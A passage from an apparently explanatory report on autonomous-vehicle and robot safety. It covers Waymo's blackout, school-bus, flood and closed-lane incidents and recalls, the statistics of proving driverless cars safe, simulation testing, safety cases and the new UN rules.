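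One international standard for walking robots exists, but it mainly addresses performance. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* ("The world's first standard for walking robots"), describes it as the fifth part of a series on test methods for service robots. It covers humanoids and robot dogs, and assesses how well they move on flat ground, stairs and slopes and over obstacles. It also considers how well they perceive their surroundings, interact with people and make decisions.

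Such tests help a buyer compare robots, and a robot that rarely stumbles will probably hurt fewer people. But none of the tests Jin describes involves pressing the emergency stop halfway up a staircase or making the robot fall with a person nearby, so a robot that climbs stairs well could still have no safe way to stop on them.

### The information a fallback needs

A safe fallback needs information about where the robot will end up and everything it might touch on the way. That included the space under the car in the Cruise crash, and for a kneeling robot it includes the floor around its feet, where a child or a crouching worker might be.

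How certain the robot must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that someone is under or against the car, *D* the harm done by moving if they are, and *W* the expected harm of waiting. If moving is otherwise harmless, it is the better choice only when

*pD* < *W*, or *p* < *W*/*D*.

Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the expected harm of waiting a few seconds in the lane. Then the car should move only if *p* is below 0.1%.

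Failing to detect anyone may be nowhere near enough to reach that level. Say a car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, and there is a 50% chance that she is underneath. If its sensors would detect a person there only 20% of the time, and never raise a false alarm, then after they detect nothing the chance is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The empty reading lowers the risk only from 50% to 44%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the sensors would have to detect a person under the car about 99.9% of the time.

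Seeing the person somewhere else is much stronger evidence. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a crash in which one of the company's robotaxis braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a pedestrian. The car stayed stopped while the pedestrian stood up and walked to the sidewalk, then moved to the side of the road and waited there for the police. That was the right order, although this is Waymo's own account and the situation was easier because the person was on their feet and in view.

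Sensors that detect contact could help where cameras and lidar have no view. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid with a sensor-covered skin that detects touch, pressure and nearby objects, according to Robotics & Automation News, and plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. The software still has to interpret such signals correctly. Cruise's car, for example, detected a slipping wheel but took two more seconds to treat the slip as a reason to stop.

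A car that has just hit someone and lacks the information it needs to move safely should usually stay still and call for help. A two-legged robot can do the same only while it has power and can balance, so it needs to find a safe place to kneel before it loses either. Waiting also causes problems, especially when many cars do it at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a blackout.

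## Waymo's robotaxis in blackouts, floods, school-bus stops and closed lanes

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 1,000 driverless taxis there. Many of them stopped at junctions and stayed there with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The company suspended its service that evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon.

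US regulators were already investigating Waymo's cars for driving past stopped school buses when, in 2026, the cars also drove into floodwater and, repeatedly, into closed freeway lanes. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, US law requires it to tell NHTSA about the defect and how it will fix it. The filing counts as a recall even if no car goes to a workshop. Waymo owns its whole fleet and usually responds by changing the software or the conditions in which the cars operate. Its filings therefore show how one company has dealt with several unusual conditions in little more than a year.

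### Why the cars asked for help

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, though sometimes a car first requested confirmation from a remote worker. These workers answer the car's question or suggest an action but do not steer, and the software then normally carries on.

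Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new. It does not explain what a person could add, but one plausible reason is that a working signal can look dark to the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one signal in 2,000 is out on an ordinary day, and that the software misses the light on one in 2,000 working signals, perhaps because of glare. About half of the signals that look dark would then be working. A car that treated one of those as a four-way stop could pull out in front of traffic with a green light, so it is sensible to ask a person.

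In a district where 90% of the signals are out, the chance that a dark-looking signal really is dark becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.9999.

During a blackout, these requests are almost pointless, but software that has no information about the blackout will keep sending them, and all the cars in the district will send them at once.

Waymo says the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and, in some cases, delays that added to the congestion. An invented queue shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the staff can clear 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes

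(60 − 40) × 15 = 300

cars are waiting. At 40 a minute, the last of them waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes for an answer. At 30 requests a minute, the same staff would have kept up easily. If demand then falls back to 30, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another half hour to clear. (A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet would be standing still.)

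The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who criticised the report on Cruise's crash, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that has nowhere to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a company may have to treat its cars as parts of one system and free particular cars first.

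Experts who spoke to Axios suspected a different cause, that the blackout had disrupted mobile networks and cut the cars off from the staff. Smith raised the same possibility, and also wondered whether the cars had received advice that their software then rejected. Waymo's post, published three days after the blackout, supports the overloaded queue, but Waymo didn't say in it how many requests the cars sent or how many cars got stuck, and didn't mention lost connections. The queue is the best-supported explanation, though it rests on the company's own account.

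Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Waymo had prepared for dark signals, and it says the cars' confirmation requests to remote staff worked well in smaller outages. A single dark signal was within each car's design conditions, but hundreds of simultaneous requests were apparently more than the staff could handle. Engineers could have tested one car at a dark junction thousands of times without discovering this. They would have had to test the fleet and staff together, at least in simulation.

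### Waiting in a traffic lane

A car that stops in the middle of a junction to wait for advice has used a fallback, but whether it has reached a minimal risk condition is debatable. Smith has argued for four years that SAE's definition of that term needs to include a minimum standard that a stop must meet.

Whether a robotaxi can reach a safe state without human help affects how engineers classify it. SAE's Level 4 covers vehicles that can drive, and reach a safe state, without human help in the conditions they were designed for. At Level 3, the system may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the better description of a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. The label fits imperfectly, because Waymo's remote staff give advice instead of driving. But Smith's objection is sound, because a car that cannot leave a junction until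 somebody responds relies on that person for part of its safety.

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The earlier calculation suggests that this should help a lot, because even where only 5% of signals are out, about 99% of those that look dark really are. The information also means that staff get fewer questions when they are busiest.

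However, the information has to reach the cars. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, called the blackout a preview of an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down mobile networks as well as power, and could block roads, which outage maps don't show. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials, which would test the cars, the staff and the city's emergency services together.

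### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Drivers generally have to wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove round a stopped school bus near children getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had occurred.

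*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change, which presumably improved other parts of the driving.

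Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined because it believed its recent updates were sufficient.

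Two months after the update, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin passed another school bus, this time because of a remote worker's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi did.

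During the blackout, remote answers came too late. In Austin the answer was wrong, even though the car had stopped correctly and had asked the right question. The software could have treated the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's sensors put the chance of active signals at 90% and that remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

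(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

So children would still be getting on or off one time in six. Waiting another minute does far less harm than hitting a child, so the car should stay where it is, or at least ask a second person.

### Did the school-bus update work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the update was complete. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* ("NHTSA opens a new investigation into Waymo"), reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

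NHTSA's finding compares periods of very different lengths. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year, including perhaps eight months of school, passed between then and the query. If the update had cut the rate of incidents by 70%, those eight months would still have produced as many incidents as 2.4 months at the old rate, more than in the two months before the update. The finding therefore shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have helped a good deal.

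Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. A car can pass a bus without a citation, since somebody has to record the event and issue one. The first case Waymo identified, in September 2025, led to no citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Still, if enforcement stayed about the same, several months without a citation would suggest that violations have become rarer since the winter.

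To judge whether the repair worked, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the update, and how often they passed it. It would also need to separate the causes, because an update can remove one cause of a violation and leave others. The January incident, for example, happened because a person gave the wrong answer, not because the repaired feature failed.

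(NHTSA is separately investigating a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. This was the low-speed Waymo crash described in the previous section.)

### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

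The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), again Waymo's own filing, describes the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" for potentially impassable water. It does not give the reason. Stopping on a fast road exposes a car to traffic from behind, so the designers may have programmed the software to avoid it. If so, they balanced the two risks wrongly for deep water, which can make a driver lose control of the car.

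The filing lists software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness had apparently been present for four years. It shows only when a car meets deep water on a fast road, which happens on few trips. Millions of miles on dry roads therefore provide almost no evidence about it, much as Ingenuity's flights over pebbles provided little evidence about flights over bare sand.

Waymo responded on the day of the incident by narrowing the ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In its filing of 6 May, Waymo described this as an interim remedy and said it was still developing a final one. NHTSA told the company to amend the filing once it had a final remedy.

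Waymo had to base the new limit on weather and location, because a rule against entering deep water would not help if the car drives into deep water when it encounters it. Waymo can check a forecast before it sends a car out, but forecasts miss some floods, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. Until Waymo changes how its cars respond to deep water, a car that encounters one of these floods may drive into it, as the car in San Antonio did.

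### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

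Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, if a lane ends and other cars are crowding in, the software could treat an empty closed lane as the safest space available. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". His account fits the second cause, although a passenger cannot tell what the software had recognised.

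In June Waymo released new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began reopening its freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

Waymo's robotaxis had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the cars hit nothing. Separately, a Waymo robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to get past police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. The robotaxi briefly went onto the shoulder,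 and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel.

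The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Potter also cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but cars with a good average can still be dangerous around road workers.

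Accounts differ on the dates of the autumn incidents. Potter says three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November and the traffic break happened the next day. KQED, writing on 17 November, places both in the previous week. KQED's dates fit the recall documents better, since the documents list three incidents on 9 November, but the Burlingame entries could also be among the eight earlier incidents.

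Press reports also disagree about the size of the new recalls, which Waymo filed on Thursday 19 November. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The June recall gave the same number, so somebody may have copied it from that filing.

The first of the two recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy. For now, the company is keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. The cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo corrected this with new software before it filed the recall.

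Hand signals are rare on an ordinary trip but common when the power fails. During the San Francisco blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that handles both dark traffic lights and hand signals poorly could wait for a remote worker before crossing one junction, then drive off against a police officer's signal at the next. Nobody has reported that this happened on 20 December, but testing dark traffic lights and hand signals separately would not show how the two problems interact.

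### What the cars detected and what Waymo changed

Waymo's remedies include new software, more context (information that the car cannot get from its own sensors) and a narrower operational design domain (ODD). Some recalls combined these remedies.

| Problem | What the cars detected | Waymo's remedy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Dark signals; cars asked for confirmation | Information about regional outages | More context |
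| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus; cars stopped, then drove on | Update to the feature that avoids obstructing buses | New software |
| Flooded road | The water; the car slowed down | Limits based on weather and location | Narrower ODD |
| Closed lanes, spring 2026 | In some cases, not the construction zone | Update, better information about closures, temporary limits on freeway driving | All three |
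| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not established | No driverless freeway trips | Narrower ODD |
| Police hand signals | Not established; cars stopped, then moved | Update | New software |

Waymo's cars detected the dark traffic lights, the floodwater and the stopped school buses. They registered that they might need help only in the blackout, and that help was slow. At the flood and the school buses, the software's programmed response was wrong. None of the cars recognised that its planned action was unsafe. Waymo's staff discovered the first school-bus case later, while monitoring the fleet.

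An alarm for unfamiliar conditions would therefore have helped little in several of these cases. School buses are familiar, and the car in San Antonio had already detected the water. A monitor that checked the planned action could have helped more by enforcing a rule such as "do not pass a bus with its stop arm out", whatever the rest of the software had calculated. Such a rule depends on detecting the stop arm reliably, but detection was not usually the problem in these cases.

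### Narrowing the ODD as a remedy

Narrowing the ODD is the quickest of the three types of remedy to apply. Waymo introduced its flood limits on the day of the incident. It can also easily verify a freeway ban by checking its records of where the cars have been against its maps. Validating new software for construction zones is harder, because Waymo has to show that the cars respond correctly to closures with missing cones, unusual signs or workers in unexpected places.

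Incident counts can mislead here. The seven cars on 18 May may have met only one or two closures, and so tested the software in one or two situations rather than seven. A month without incidents after an update may mean that the update works, or only that road crews closed few lanes on the cars' routes. The June update seemed good enough for Waymo to reopen its service, but at least eleven incidents followed in the autumn. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, one cannot tell whether the update failed outright or improved the software too little.

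A narrower ODD works best when the company can recognise the boundary before a car reaches it. A map can show every freeway and any planned closure that the road authority announces, but not a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago. A police officer may also start directing traffic at any junction, so Waymo could not sensibly avoid hand signals by narrowing the ODD and had to change the software instead.

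School buses run at fairly regular times, so Waymo could have stayed away from the affected districts in the mornings and afternoons, as the Texas authorities asked. The company judged that its software update made this unnecessary. The January incident suggests that a temporary limit would have been safer, at least until Waymo had evidence from more encounters with buses. But a limit would have left some passengers without a ride, and human drivers were also passing the same bus on the morning of 12 January.

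Narrowing the ODD can also move risk elsewhere. Passengers who can no longer take a driverless freeway trip may ride through city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, or drive themselves. The DMV was concerned about road workers, and the ban protects them from Waymo's cars. Whether it also reduces total injuries depends on how often the cars crash on each kind of road, and serious crashes are so rare that measuring those rates takes many millions of miles.

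## How much evidence shows that a driverless car is safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can travel a long way without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they do no worse than existing traffic. They used the death rate on US roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark.

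### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, and statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make the luck rarer than 5%. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

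Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about three per *n* miles. To get a bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

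The distance a driverless car must be tested depends on the level of confidence required and on whether the test counts deaths or injuries. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance required without a death to 64 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the car matches the human injury rate.

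Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a fatal crash. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance, with only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed to show that a car's death rate is below the human rate rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take far longer. For a car with a death rate near the human one, it would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths expected. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

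By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. That is not enough to settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. The national death rate would be a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways as well as city streets.

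### Conditions that rarely come up

The calculation treats every mile alike, but a car meets some conditions constantly and others almost never. Suppose a condition arises once in 100,000 miles. In 200 million miles, the fleet meets it 2,000 times. Even if the cars handle it correctly every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/2,000, or one failure in 667 encounters. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet the condition 20 times in that week, so the perfect record is compatible with a failure about every eight months.

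| How often the condition arises | Encounters in 200 million miles | Highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 20 | 14% |
| Once in 100 million miles | 2 | 78% |

(The last two rows use the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too crude for so few encounters.)

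The bound also holds only if the car stays the same. Waymo pools its miles across software and hardware versions because splitting them would leave too few in each group. But a software release in August 2025 made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and more miles on earlier versions could not have revealed that fault.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. Waymo plots its 95% confidence intervals on charts, but the approximate intervals here are calculated from the counts and treat the human rate as exact.

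| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Most of the drop in injury crashes was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number (88 against 169). These include cases where another driver hits the robotaxi from behind, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

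Estimates of a driverless car's safety depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on similar roads, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison over 56.7 million miles. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of such crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes, which probably understates the human rates slightly.

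Another objection is that average human drivers are a low standard, since they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for its driverless cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

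Nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so the effect of drink and distraction is harder to remove. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%. A generous allowance for human drivers would treat these shares as not overlapping, subtract them all from the 58 expected serious crashes, and leave the miles unchanged. About 27 crashes would remain, and Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer.

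Some limits of the comparison are more serious than the benchmark. It covers only surface streets, so the 95% figure is not evidence against the California DMV's freeway ban. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and its cities get little or no snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, to match the way police data count vehicles. The count also omits dangerous manoeuvres, such as passing a school bus or entering a closed lane, when the car hits nothing.

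An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main result. Researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that weren't crashes on public roads. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

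The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. If they had counted 50% more of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been about 52%. The result also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

San Francisco stands out because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies looked at different outcomes and periods, and Waymo's benchmark for the city is unusually high, at 3.4 times the human injury rate it uses for Phoenix. It is unclear how much each difference contributes.

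IIHS is more critical of the data than of Waymo. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the results show greater safety "on a limited scale", and that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

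There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same city streets. Two groups reached similar figures for injuries by different methods, and only a very large error in the benchmark could reverse the result. The evidence is much weaker for particular situations, especially those that rarely cause crashes but could cause a serious one.

### Replaying crashes and inventing them

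Engineers can create dangerous situations on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this as scenario-based testing, which evaluates a car on representative and safety-critical situations as well as on total mileage.

Past crashes are one source of scenarios. In *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo collected fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated most of them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is less impressive because software that keeps to the speed limit may prevent a crash caused by speeding without having to react to anything. The 82% is better evidence of how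 the software copes with other people's mistakes.

Neither figure covers new kinds of crash. A collection of human drivers' crashes is unlikely to include one in which the car pulls over with a pedestrian underneath, as a Cruise car did.

A set of scenarios does not give a crash rate, because it does not include how often each scenario occurs. Engineers can estimate a rate by simulating ordinary traffic at random, but crashes are then as rare as on the road. Importance sampling addresses this problem. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulation and then weight each result by the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

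Suppose the car in front brakes violently in one encounter out of 10,000, and the software under test crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one per million encounters. To see 100 crashes, enough for an error of about 10%, engineers would have to simulate 100 million ordinary encounters. If they make the car in front brake violently in half of all runs, they get 100 crashes in only 20,000 runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

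(100 × 0.0002) / 20,000 = 0.000001,

the right answer from one five-thousandth of the work.

Real traffic has many more variables than one braking car, and testers have to find out which combinations are dangerous. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, could search for them, but crashes are so rare that the software hardly ever gets a useful reward. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated drivers could then learn when a hostile move, such as cutting in, would test the car most.

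The team drove a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it, and found that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, 275 million miles of evidence would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses dense reinforcement learning to generate tests.

The method reduces only random error faster. In the braking example, the weights are based on one violent stop in 10,000 encounters. If the real rate is one in 2,000, the estimated crash rate is five times too low, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The simulator may also get the car's response wrong, perhaps because it models rain on the lidar badly. If in one encounter out of 100,000 it shows a safe outcome where a real car would crash, the real crash rate is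 11 per million encounters instead of one.

To establish a very low crash rate in simulation, engineers therefore need a simulator that makes mistakes even less often than the car crashes, and showing this takes a great deal of real driving. Putting a real car on the track, as Feng and colleagues did, removes some errors about how the car moves, but not errors about how other people drive. A simulator will include a flooded road or a police officer's hand signals only if somebody has put them in. Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of the software, since some of its errors affect both, and for finding failures, which engineers can then check on a track.

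### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Waymo uses its safety case, the structured argument introduced in the first section, to judge whether its cars are safe enough. It does not treat its crash statistics as proof that they are.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman helped to write it. The developer must state its safety claims, back them with argument and evidence, work through long lists of possible hazards, and get an independent assessment. After release, the developer must keep checking that its assumptions still hold. The standard does not prescribe a particular road test or pass mark.

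A small part of a case about floods might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect water that may be too deep | Track tests with real water |
| The software stops or turns off before reaching it | Simulation, with some runs repeated on a track |
| Stopping there does not create a worse danger from behind | Traffic data and simulation |
| Staff learn of a failure in time to withdraw the other cars | Fleet records and drills |

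In San Antonio, a Waymo car detected the water and drove in anyway. It would have been wrong to conclude from good detection that the car was safe, though the conclusion would have seemed reasonable. If a safety argument states each claim that connects detection to safety, a reviewer can notice when one has no evidence.

A long safety case can look more convincing than it is, even when the evidence for each claim is fairly good. If a developer is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims and the conclusion needs all ten, it should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Independent assessment matters because a safety case may also omit a claim that nobody thought of, and the people who write it usually want to conclude that the car is safe.

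Waymo uses its own framework to examine each candidate release at three levels: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and the company's operations. Each level has acceptance criteria, and the overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To assess collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, a higher standard than the average driver. After release, it uses crash data to check whether its assessment was correct.

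Waymo's data page describes these steps but does not list the numerical criteria, so readers cannot use it to check whether a particular release met them. The release that caused the school-bus failures presumably went through the same process, which would mean the process missed how a change to one part of the software affected another. This is one known miss among many releases, but it shows that an overall reduction in crashes does not prove that every change is safe.

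### What the UN rules require

Safety cases are also central to the UN rules adopted in June 2026, which come as two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to an agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides how much of it to put into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must tell the UN why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an older agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, but the objection period in the UN notice means No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

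The central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. To show this, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system, open to audit, from development through to use on the road;
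- submit a safety case;
- show that its simulators, track tests and road tests are credible;
- monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events;
- fit a device that records safety data.

Regulators can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Sidley also quotes general rules of behaviour from the draft, including one that when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's software in Tempe probably would not have met that rule, because it held back full braking whenever this could not prevent the crash.

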